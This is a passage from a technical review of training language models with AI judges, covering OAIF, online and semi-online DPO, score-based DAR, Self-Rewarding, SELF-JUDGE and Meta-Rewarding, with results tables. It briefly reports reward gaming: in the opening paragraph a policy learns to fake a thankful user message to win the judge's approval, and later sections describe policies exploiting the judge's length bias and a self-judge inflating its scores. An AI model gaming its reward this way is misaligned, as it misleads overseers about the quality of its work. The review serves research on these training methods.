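It is easy to change what a prompted judge rewards. In early helpfulness experiments, the policy learned to continue the conversation with a message from the user thanking it for being so helpful. Guo and colleagues added a line to the judge's prompt saying to count such responses as unhelpful, and the behaviour stopped. Correcting a reward model would have required new labels and another round of training.

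They tested this control more systematically with length. In one prompt, they told the judge to prefer the shorter response when two were similar in quality. In another, they asked for the response that was "more helpful and shorter". They kept the rest of the set-up the same.

| Instruction to the judge | Average length | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
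| Helpful and very short | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |
| SFT model, for comparison | | 3.19 |

The policy followed the instructions, but the quality of its responses fell. Responses a third as long were barely better than the SFT model's and scored below the 3.44 that raters gave offline DPO in the earlier comparison. The raters may themselves have favoured longer answers, in which case the true loss in quality is smaller.

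Length is an easy test because both the judge and the researchers can measure it directly. Guo and colleagues suggest that prompts could also express values such as impartiality, but they did not try this. A judge may apply a vague principle less reliably than it compares lengths.

### Fresh samples or a better judge?

Moving from offline DPO to OAIF changes several things at once. The policy learns from its own current responses instead of older text by other models, it gets verdicts on those responses during training, and PaLM 2-L replaces the human labellers. Guo and colleagues' main comparison therefore can't separate the effects of these changes.

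In another run, the OAIF researchers trained a policy with online DPO but used the fixed reward model from RLAIF to judge the responses. As in OAIF, the responses were sampled from the current policy, and the reward model had been trained on labels from PaLM 2-L. The resulting policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30 percent of comparisons with the OAIF policy, according to Gemini Pro. So online DPO did better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model, and asking PaLM 2-L directly did better still.

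Guo and colleagues attribute the second gain to the reward model becoming less accurate as the policy changes. But a reward model also only approximates the judge that labelled its data, so it would be somewhat less accurate than the judge even on familiar text. Running offline DPO on PaLM 2-L's labels would have helped separate the effect of the judge from the effect of timing, but they did not include such a run.

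Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the samples. They relabelled four public datasets using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. For the online policy, they first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels, then used it to compare fresh samples. Both policies also had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss. The online policy therefore had no better source of preferences than the offline one, and its judge was no larger than the policy itself.

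The online policy still generally did better than the offline policy at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best result was higher on all four tasks, although training too long made both kinds of policy worse. Fresh samples can therefore help without a stronger judge. Tang and colleagues went on to test several explanations for the online advantage.

They first tested whether the variety of the data mattered. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. In random order, the policy did little better than with the old offline data, except on the Chat Arena dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs only need to roughly match the policy's current stage.

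Better responses didn't close the gap either. When the finished online policy wrote both responses in every pair, an offline policy trained on those pairs was only slightly better than the SFT model. This result seems to conflict with RSO's argument that pairs should come from the best policy. Tang and colleagues got better results when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which keeps the data close to what the policy can already write. RSO may have worked partly because its selected responses also came from the SFT model.

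The online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones but were worse at identifying the preferred response in a pair. When Tang and colleagues used the policies' own probabilities to classify pairs in the original dataset, the offline policies got 60 to 70 percent right and the online ones slightly under half. Offline training can widen the probability gap between a winner and a loser by making both less likely, which improves classification without making the policy more likely to write the winner. In online training, the pairs are always responses the policy is currently likely to write, so each update affects its output.

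The difference shrank only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. With a loss that only imitates the winning response, online data kept its advantage on most tasks, but shuffled online data worked about as well as ordered data. Timing may therefore matter because of losses such as DPO and IPO, which train the policy away from the losing response as well as toward the winning one.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the advantage. An initial policy may rarely write the responses that distinguish a good policy from the best one, so its samples carry little information about them. One update moves it closer to the best policy, which makes its next samples more informative and the following update better still.

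In their simplified model, on-policy DPO needs pairs in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while a learner restricted to the initial policy's samples can need them in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that verdicts are sampled exactly from that model. A language-model judge has systematic errors that more samples won't remove, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge can cause overfitting or degeneration.

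These results suggest that OAIF gained from both fresh samples and a strong judge. The size experiment shows how much the judge mattered on summaries, and Tang and colleagues show that fresh samples help when the source of preferences stays the same. Neither measures how much of the gain came from each cause, and the two causes may well reinforce each other, since a strong judge is most useful on the responses the policy currently produces.

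### How often to refresh the samples

OAIF draws new samples at every step, which takes a lot of compute and makes generation, judging and training wait for one another. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the interval between rounds of sampling. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and took every verdict from the same 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene. It scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the preference pair.

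The offline policy in this experiment also learned from its own initial samples, so the comparison measures only the effect of keeping them up to date. GPT-4 judged the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results and GPT-4o the Arena-Hard results below:

| Training | New samples from | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | the initial model only | 53.2 | 38.2 |
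| Semi-online DPO | the model updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | the model updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | the current model | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Training on up-to-date samples added 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard, using the same fixed reward model throughout. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform about equally well. That is fair for an interval of five steps, but at ten steps the policy was seven points behind on Arena-Hard, well outside the reported margins of error.

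On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, training worked with much longer intervals between sample refreshes. Offline DPO raised accuracy on the Math500 benchmark from 47.4 to 53.7 percent. Refreshing the samples every 100 steps raised it to 58.9 percent, and refreshing them at every step raised it to 58.7 percent. On the open-ended prompts, training with the same 100-step interval was unstable. The reward model used for those prompts may be the reason, since a policy can drift towards whatever a reward model overrates, which is less of a risk when a program checks the answers. But the two experiments also used different amounts of data and different training settings.

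The policy still picked up the reward model's biases when trained on fresh samples. Responses to open-ended prompts grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model favoured length. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose checkpoints.

A longer interval lets many machines generate and label the next batch in parallel while training continues. Others avoid online training altogether because of the cost. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the policy generates a batch of pairs before training starts or resumes, and researchers mix these with older data. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, uses only offline DPO. Its SFT model attempts each task several times, and pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives about 21,000 pairs in all. An agent's attempt can take far longer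 to produce than a summary, so generating new attempts at every training step would be much more expensive.

Labeling only the most informative pairs is another way to reduce judge calls. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested such a method in online DPO with judges ranging from a small classifier to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Choosing pairs at random often did as well or better. Fresh samples may already be varied enough that careful selection adds little.

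Even with continuous refreshing, online preference training can only use responses that the policy produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If the policy never writes a good answer to a prompt, the judge can only pick the better of two poor ones.

### Scores in place of preferences

OAIF reduces each comparison to a winner and a loser, however close the two responses were. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, instead asked the judge to score each response from 1 to 10. They first tested whether such scores agree with people better than pairwise verdicts do, using ten language models and three tasks. In all 28 comparisons with usable results, the scores came out ahead:

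| Judge and format | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, scores | 74.97% | 73.25% | 73.89% |
| Qwen2-72B, pairwise | 71.35% | 71.15% | 67.19% |
| GPT-4, scores | 76.12% | 73.81% | 79.08% |
| GPT-4, pairwise | 72.91% | 73.67% | 55.64% |

This is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found with SLiC-HF's fine-tuned judges. As an explanation, He and colleagues suggest that a prompt with two responses is longer and harder for a model to handle. They also found a strong position bias. Averaged over models and tasks, the pairwise judges agreed with people 63.03 percent of the time when people's preferred response came first and 69.30 percent when it came second. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the figures on summaries were 27.53 and 93.80 percent.

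However, He and colleagues took each pairwise verdict from the judge's written answer, whereas OAIF averages the token probabilities over both orders. Suppose people prefer response A, and the judge gives A a probability of 0.45 when it comes first and 0.80 when it comes second. He and colleagues would count one wrong verdict and one right, for an agreement of 50 percent. OAIF would average the probabilities to 0.625 and correctly choose A. The comparison by He and colleagues therefore probably understates how well OAIF's pairwise judge would do.

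Ties complicate the comparison in the other direction, because whole-number scores often give two responses the same mark. The scoring judges' agreement depends on how ties are counted, which He and colleagues don't specify.

Their training method, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR), does not form pairs at all. The policy writes four responses to a prompt and the judge scores each. Subtracting the average of the four scores and rescaling gives each response an advantage $A$, which is positive if the response was better than average. The policy then trains on all four by supervised fine-tuning, with the weight

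$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the latest version of the policy, which wrote the responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it holds the policy to $\pi_t$. The second factor lowers the weight of responses that have become much more likely than they were under the SFT model.

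In the main experiments, $\alpha + \beta$ was 0.05, and He and colleagues capped the weight at 20. Ignoring the second factor, a response reaches the cap at an advantage of 0.15, since $e^{0.15/0.05} = e^3 \approx 20$. At an advantage of $-0.15$, its weight is about 0.05. So although DAR starts from fine-grained scores, its weights come close to dividing responses into two groups, better and worse than average.

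He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo compared the results with the SFT model's responses:

| Method | Feedback | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | human preferences | 67.17% | 81.34% | 77.91% |
| Online DPO | AI preferences | 78.47% | 89.77% | 83.55% |
| RLOO, a reinforcement learning method | AI scores | 80.23% | 88.33% | 84.59% |
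| Fine-tuning on the best of four | AI scores | 98.07% | 88.26% | 84.37% |
| DAR | AI scores | 98.27% | 92.67% | 85.84% |

The first two rows show the advantage of online DPO again, this time with open models and a different evaluator. DAR did better than online DPO on every task, and the methods that used scores generally needed a third to a fifth as many judgments.

The choice of learning method seems to explain much of DAR's lead in win rate, so the scores did not necessarily cause it. RLOO learned from the same kind of scores and finished within two points of online DPO on every task. On summaries, imitating the best of four responses did almost as well as DAR, though its summaries averaged 409 characters against DAR's 250. On helpfulness, DAR has a clearer advantage over online DPO, because it won more often with responses little more than half as long.

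Scores have since become a common form of feedback in online training, often through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares the rewards of several responses to one prompt. If a judge gives two responses the same score, GRPO favours neither. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore evaluates judges by how often they produce such ties, as well as by their accuracy and the performance of the policies they train.

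## Putting the judge inside the policy: Self-Rewarding and SELF-JUDGE, early 2024

OAIF did best with a judge much larger than the policy, which doesn't help a team training its strongest model. Two methods from early 2024 use the model being trained as the judge. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, published in January, the model scores its own responses and trains on them in rounds. In SELF-JUDGE, published in February, a frozen copy of the starting model compares fresh pairs of responses at every training step. Both methods first teach the model to judge, which requires some outside preference labels.

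### Scoring its own answers in rounds

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 2 70B and two small datasets: 3,200 prompts with good human-written answers, and 1,630 examples of judging. They had to construct the judging examples because Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, has several human-ranked answers to each prompt but no scores or reasons. They had a fine-tuned Llama write a justification and a score for each answer, and kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

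The judging prompt has the model add up to five points, one each for relevance, covering much of the question, giving a useful basic answer, clear organisation and expert quality. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6 percent using another prompt that described each of five grades as a whole.

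One round runs as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores each response three times, and the average becomes its pointwise score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the trained policy starts the next round.

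Supervised fine-tuning on the two datasets produced the first model, M1. M1 made 3,964 pairs for training M2, which made 6,942 pairs for training M3.

Researchers disagree about what to call this schedule. Lee, Kim and colleagues, who developed SELF-JUDGE, call it off-policy, while the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls iterative DPO on-policy because each round samples from the latest policy. One pass over M1's data takes about 250 updates at 16 pairs per update, so the schedule is closest to the semi-online training that Lanchantin and colleagues later studied, with a long interval between samples.

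| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The final win rate was higher than the leaderboard's figures for Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M3's response to a plain SFT model's 62.5 percent of the time and the SFT model's 9.8 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. But the responses became 2.3 times as long, and these win rates don't correct for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. They also judged responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and again found a larger advantage in later rounds, though human judges can favour long answers too.

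The more unusual claim is that the policy became a better judge as it trained, even though the later rounds contained no judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because judging is another form of instruction following. The evidence is thin because the test covered only about 190 prompts, so gains of 1.7 and 1.3 points could be noise, although the correlation with human rankings also rose in both rounds. Most of the improvement, from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, came from the judging examples used before the first round.

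Those examples also made the loop productive. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model often failed to give a valid score, and its valid scores tended towards 4, so few responses differed enough in score to form a pair. The first round yielded 541 pairs instead of 3,964, and the resulting policies improved much less.

Rejected responses were necessary too. When Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 responses with perfect scores to the supervised data and skipped DPO, the resulting model won 29 percent of comparisons with the SFT model and lost 30 percent. SLiC-HF had shown a similar advantage for training on rejected as well as preferred responses.

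Self-rewarding did little to improve mathematics and logical reasoning. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 57.51 percent for M1 to 53.13 percent for M3. Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. They ran three rounds in one setting and did no safety evaluation.

### Teaching one model to answer and compare

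A judge that writes out its reasoning is slow to consult at every training step. SELF-JUDGE uses a pairwise judge that answers with a single token, which makes on-policy training affordable. Lee and colleagues build it through what they call judge-augmented supervised fine-tuning. From a set $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, they make two kinds of example:

$$\mathcal{D}^{+} = \{(x,\, y_w)\} \;\cup\; \{(C(x, y_w, y_l),\, J)\}$$

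The first kind is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. In the second, $C$ is a prompt that shows both responses and asks which is better, and the target $J$ is the letter "A" or "B". Every pair appears in both orders to discourage position bias. One model learns both tasks together, and the policy is initialized from it.

During training, a frozen copy of that model judges each pair of fresh responses, averaging its choice-token probabilities over both orders, and also serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss. DPO already keeps a reference model in memory, so the judge adds no further weights.

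In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They made the judging examples from 43,835 human comparisons in the "base" part of the data. For some models, they added preferred responses from the "online" part, which came from a more advanced assistant. They tested each model as a judge on held-out pairs and as a policy on the older version of AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

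| Training | Accuracy as judge | AlpacaEval win rate as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 66.11% | |
| Judging examples only | 66.49% | |
| Judging examples and base responses | 68.32% | 5.78% |
| Judging examples, base and online responses | 67.84% | 20.26% |

Learning to write good responses improved the judge by 1.8 points. But the most accurate judge was a very poor policy, so Lee and colleagues started their main run from the model in the last row, which was a slightly less accurate judge but wrote much better responses. Even that model was a weaker policy than one trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which won 24.75 percent of the time. Learning to judge may therefore have lowered the quality of its responses.

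Mixed training helped a larger model more. With 13 billion parameters, including the ordinary responses raised judge accuracy from 66.86 to 72.13 percent. This is encouraging for self-judging because scaling up the policy also improves the judge, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Comparison with DPO, RSO and RLHF

After preference training on the helpfulness dialogues, the results were:

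| Method | Source of verdicts | AlpacaEval | VicunaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | 24.75% | 50.00% | 4.63 |
| DPO | human labels | 35.14% | 60.63% | 4.73 |
| RSO | separate pairwise judge | 34.27% | 64.38% | 4.42 |
| RAFT | reward model | 32.50% | 59.38% | 4.43 |
| ReST | reward model | 27.43% | 55.00% | 4.53 |
| RLHF | reward model | 33.46% | 53.75% | 4.29 |
| SELF-JUDGE | frozen copy of the starting policy | 44.88% | 76.25% | 4.80 |

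VicunaEval compares a model's responses to 80 questions with those of the SFT model, and MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations out of 10. SELF-JUDGE led on all three benchmarks, slightly on MT-Bench and by almost ten points on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval lead is far too large to be sampling noise.

GPT-4 graded all three benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues report no human evaluation. The AlpacaEval results are also not corrected for length. In one of their examples, the policies were asked for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. The ReST policy answered in one sentence, while the SELF-JUDGE policy wrote a paragraph about his career. Lee and colleagues count the extra information in its favour, but a reader who only wanted the name might not see it as an advantage.

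The comparison with RSO is also imperfect. Lee and colleagues drew eight candidates per prompt and accepted at most one, while RSO's inventors drew 64 and kept eight. They did not tune hyperparameters for any method, and they did not run OAIF or Self-Rewarding as baselines. They argue against Self-Rewarding because off-policy training did worse in their own experiments, but those experiments did not include Self-Rewarding's repeated rounds. The experiments also do not show whether SELF-JUDGE would beat a separate judge that, like OAIF's, also judged fresh samples.

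A further experiment explains much of the lead. Lee and colleagues began three DPO runs from the same jointly trained model and changed only the pairs:

| Pairs | AlpacaEval | VicunaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs from the dataset | 28.57% | 58.75% | 4.68 |
| Samples from the starting model, labelled by the judge | 32.03% | 64.38% | 4.59 |
| Fresh samples from the current policy, labelled by the judge | 44.88% | 76.25% | 4.80 |

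The judge was the same in the last two rows, so fresh samples account for nearly 13 points on AlpacaEval. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found with a judge no larger than the policy. The first row is harder to explain, because DPO reached 35.14 percent when it started from the ordinary SFT model but only 28.57 percent from the model that had also learned to judge. SELF-JUDGE thus appears to start at a disadvantage and more than make up for it through on-policy training.

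Lee and colleagues also let the current policy judge its own responses, so that the judge changed with every update. The AlpacaEval win rate was 42.38 percent and the MT-Bench score was 4.67, compared with 44.88 percent and 4.80 with the frozen judge. They conclude that a frozen judge has an advantage. With one run of each kind, a difference of 2.5 points in win rate is weak evidence, but the changing judge has no obvious benefit. It doesn't save memory, because DPO still needs the frozen reference model.

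### Choice probabilities as rewards

If the judge computes a probability for each response, reinforcement learning could maximise that probability directly, without DPO. Lee and colleagues tried this in standard RLHF. The judge compared each policy response with the human-preferred response to the same prompt, and PPO used the choice-token probability of the policy response as its reward.

| Reward | AlpacaEval |
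|---|---|
| Reward model | 33.46% |
| Judge trained on judging examples only | 26.18% |
| Judge trained on judging examples and base responses | 29.63% |
| Judge trained on judging examples, base and online responses | 28.46% |

All three judges were slightly more accurate than the reward model on held-out pairs, so poor accuracy can't explain the result. The worst of them left the policy barely better than the SFT model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the probability does not behave like a pointwise score under the Bradley-Terry model. One reason is that the model's sigmoid compresses the difference between the rewards of the policy's response and the human one into a probability $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases PPO's reward by 0.40, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by only 0.09, even though the two improvements are similar in log-odds (2.20 and 2.40). The compression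 is equally severe near zero, so when the human response is much better than anything the policy writes, every response gets a reward close to 0 and PPO has little to learn from. Overconfident judges make this worse by pushing more probabilities to the extremes.

RSO takes the logit of the same kind of probability, which undoes the squashing, and uses it only to choose which candidates to keep. PPO uses the size of every reward to update the policy, so errors in scale do more damage. Lee and colleagues did not try the logit as a reward for PPO, and it is unclear how much of the four-to-seven-point shortfall it would have recovered. The logit would still be wrong if the judge were badly calibrated. DPO avoids the problem by using only the order of the two responses.

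### Principles and rationales

Lee and colleagues used the UltraFeedback dataset to test whether training on reasons makes a better judge. In this dataset, GPT-4 rated responses to about 64,000 prompts on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and explained each rating. The researchers trained one judge on overall verdicts, one on a separate verdict for each of the four principles, and one on separate verdicts followed by GPT-4's explanations.

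| Training | Accuracy as judge | AlpacaEval win rate as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.9% | |
| Overall verdicts | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts by principle | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| Verdicts by principle, with rationales | 84.0% | 65.7% |

In the training text, the rationale comes after the letter, whereas Self-Rewarding puts the rationale first. At judging time the model can stop after one token, so it benefits from training on rationales without having to write them. The response that wins on more of the four principles wins overall, and average probability breaks ties.

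The policy's win rate fell by eight points when splitting verdicts by principle raised the number of judging examples from about 57,000 to 203,000. Adding rationales recovered most of the loss, perhaps because they are ordinary prose and training on them helps preserve the model's writing ability.

Preference training then almost erased the differences. SELF-JUDGE reached 80.75 percent on AlpacaEval with the plain judge and 79.98 percent with the judge trained on principles and rationales. Offline DPO reached 80.25 percent, so SELF-JUDGE no longer had the ten-point lead it had with the helpfulness dialogues. On MT-Bench the two SELF-JUDGE policies kept a modest advantage, scoring 6.00 and 6.12 against 5.74 for offline DPO. UltraFeedback's responses came from several capable models, so offline training may have had better data.

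SELF-JUDGE also depends on preference labels from outside the policy. Its judge learned from human comparisons in one setting and from GPT-4's ratings in the other. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and graded the benchmarks, so a policy that had learned GPT-4's preferences would score well whether or not people shared them. When two responses had equal ratings, Lee and colleagues labelled the longer one as better, which directly trains the judge to favour longer responses.

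### Choosing among sixteen responses at inference

A policy that can judge can also filter its own output after training. In self-rejection, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and runs a knockout tournament among them, as SLiC-HF does for its training pairs. The user sees only the winner. Sixteen responses need $8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15$ comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120.

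However, each comparison takes more than one call to the model. If the judge compares two responses on four principles, in both orders, it needs eight calls per match and 120 for a tournament of sixteen responses. Each call generates a single token, so rereading the responses may take little compute compared with writing all sixteen, but the model has to do both for every prompt a user sends.

| Policy trained on UltraFeedback | One response | Best of 16 |
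|---|---|---|
| SELF-JUDGE, overall verdicts | 80.75% | 84.47% |
| SELF-JUDGE, principles and rationales | 79.98% | 88.39% |

The more accurate judge had not produced a better policy on AlpacaEval, but it was better at selecting responses, adding 8.4 points compared with the plain judge's 3.7. It also chose shorter and less repetitive responses, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain its larger gain. On MT-Bench, the same tournament raised its score only from 6.12 to 6.14, partly because Lee and colleagues did not use self-rejection on questions that require the model's single most likely answer.

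The 88.39 percent figure is not comparable with the other methods' single-response scores. An RLHF policy could also generate sixteen responses and use its reward model to choose one, but the reward model would then have to be deployed alongside the policy.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure, starting each round from the policy with principles and rationales that the previous round had produced. The policy improved by less each round, and its accuracy as a judge held steady.

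### Keeping the strength of a preference

Three months after SELF-JUDGE, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, kept the frozen copy as judge but trained the policy to match its choice-token probability instead of a bare verdict. If $p$ is the judge's probability for the first response, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,p \log \hat{p} + (1-p)\log(1-\hat{p})\,\big], \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_1) - \Delta(y_2)]\big)$$

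Here $\hat{p}$ is the preference implied by the policy's probabilities, with $\Delta$ defined as in the DPO loss. The gradient is proportional to $\hat{p} - p$, so it is zero when they are equal. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training stops widening the gap $\Delta(y_1) - \Delta(y_2)$ once it reaches 4.05, and shrinks the gap if it grows larger. DPO, which corresponds to $p = 1$, would keep widening it.

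To get pairs of varied strength without comparing every possible pair, Zhai and colleagues score each response by its probability of beating a blank response. They pair the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and the judge then compares each pair directly. Even if these probabilities are all close to 1, as they were for Lee and colleagues, they can still be used to rank the responses as long as the small differences are in the right order.

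Most of the tests used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The table gives scores from two reward models trained on human preferences, averaged over four runs:

| Method | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.896 | 2.24 |
| IPO | 0.925 | 2.44 |
| RLHF | 0.932 | 2.78 |
| Online self-preferring | 0.958 | 2.97 |
| RLHF, 2% of the human data | 0.924 | 1.82 |
| Online self-preferring, 2% of the human data | 0.955 | 3.01 |

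The last row is surprising because the policy did as well as before with a much less accurate judge. With 2 percent of the data, the judge agreed with people on only 57 percent of dialogue pairs and 62 percent of summary pairs, down from about 70 percent with all the data. Soft labels can partly explain this, because a judge that is nearly guessing can give probabilities near 0.5 and so teach the policy little that is wrong. Zhai and colleagues found that hard verdicts with the DPO loss did not work in the same low-data setting. But they also report that the judge favoured long responses and that outputs grew longer during training. If the scoring models share this bias toward length, that could produce the same result, and the paper has no human evaluation to test this.

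Models that can already judge need no human comparisons. Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed with people on 67 percent of summary pairs without further training. Zhai and colleagues gave it 200 prompts with 21 samples each, which makes about 2,000 pairs. GPT-4 preferred the self-trained model's summaries to those from before self-training 95 percent of the time.

### Judging the judgments

Neither Self-Rewarding nor SELF-JUDGE trains the judge further once preference training has begun. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, adds this training to Self-Rewarding by giving the model a third role as meta-judge, in which it evaluates its own judgments.

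The policy, which started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven responses to each prompt and judges each response eleven times. The procedure then picks the one response whose scores vary most, since its judgments are the least certain. The meta-judge compares those judgments in pairs, in both orders, and an Elo-style rating formula ranks them. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with pairs of responses.

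The researchers also changed how the ordinary pairs are made, because self-rewarding had made responses much longer. Suppose scores for one prompt range from 3 to 5, and the tolerance is 0.4 of that range. Every response that scores at least 4.2 counts as good, and the shortest of these becomes the preferred response. Every response that scores at most 3.8 counts as bad, and the longest of these becomes the rejected one. This change kept the average length near 2,000 characters over four rounds.

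The following are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the same kind of length control for both methods:

| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start, after fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* credits the difference to judge training. This is less certain because the judge trained only in the first two rounds, and the two methods were just 0.6 points apart after the third. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1 and 27.3 percent, with margins of error of about two points each. The judge itself improved little on a test of 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had given a consistent verdict. It agreed with GPT-4 55.95 percent of the time before any training and 57.44 percent after four rounds.

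Judge training stopped early because the meta-judge had become biased. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. When two judgments gave equal scores, it came to choose the first one 88 percent of the time. As a result, the judge learned to give high scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell good responses from very good ones. Although the instructions asked for whole numbers, the judge also began to give scores such as 4.75, which restored some of the lost detail.

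A larger, separate judge does not always train a policy better than the policy's own scores do. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with four times as many parameters as the policy, to choose the response pairs in the first round, the win rate was 24.63 percent, compared with 27.85 percent when they used the policy's own scores. They suspect that the reward model's length bias caused the difference.

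### From 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2024, a frontier model was judging its own responses in training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had its model give itself feedback on open-ended questions, combining several judgments by vote. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 with a single judgment and 89.6 with six votes, while the best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7. Guo and colleagues had warned that self-judging limits the judge to the policy's size, but this matters less when the policy is already about as good a judge as any available.

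Later work has tried to fix some of these weaknesses. Self-rewarding had done little for mathematics, where a single score for a long solution doesn't identify the wrong step. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model compares candidate next steps as it works through a problem, and each comparison produces a preference pair for that step. *URPO* (2025) trains the judge throughout, using GRPO on batches that mix problems with checkable answers, open-ended prompts for which the policy scores its own responses, and preference data with known verdicts. The known verdicts give the judge an outside standard to learn from, which the meta-judge lacked.

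Several 2026 papers again use verdicts as rewards for reinforcement learning. In *AudioRSI*, which trains models to reason about sound, a copy of the policy compares each line of reasoning with a reference and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This resembles the set-up that failed for Lee and colleagues, but it doesn't depend on calibrated token probabilities. It also gives equal weight to a second reward for the correct final answer. As a baseline, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* uses a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B that scores one answer at a time and gives a reward of 1 if it judges the answer correct.

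Theoretical work on self-rewarding has had to simplify the judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the policy's log-probability for a response as the reward, with no judging prompt. Training then makes the policy's likely responses even more likely, so guarantees for this case don't carry over directly to a model that reads a rubric and writes out a score. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises the concern that training a model to agree with itself may make its bad behaviour more fixed, which neither of the 2024 papers tested. In one of its set-ups, a model scores its own answers from 0 to 5 and is then trained on the answers with their scores attached.

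Agents pose another difficulty, because the judge may have to decide what to check as well as whether a response passes. *DRACO* (2026) compares the rubrics that a policy, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote for its own attempts at long tasks with those from GPT-5.4. The policy wrote 3.8 criteria per attempt, and GPT-5.4 wrote 5.1. Most of the policy's criteria resembled one of GPT-5.4's, but they covered fewer than half of the criteria GPT-5.4 listed. GPT-5.4's lists also vary when it is asked twice, but they overlap more with each other than with the policy's. A policy may judge well against its own criteria and still leave some of its faults unpenalised because the criteria don't cover them.

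## Training judges to reason before they choose

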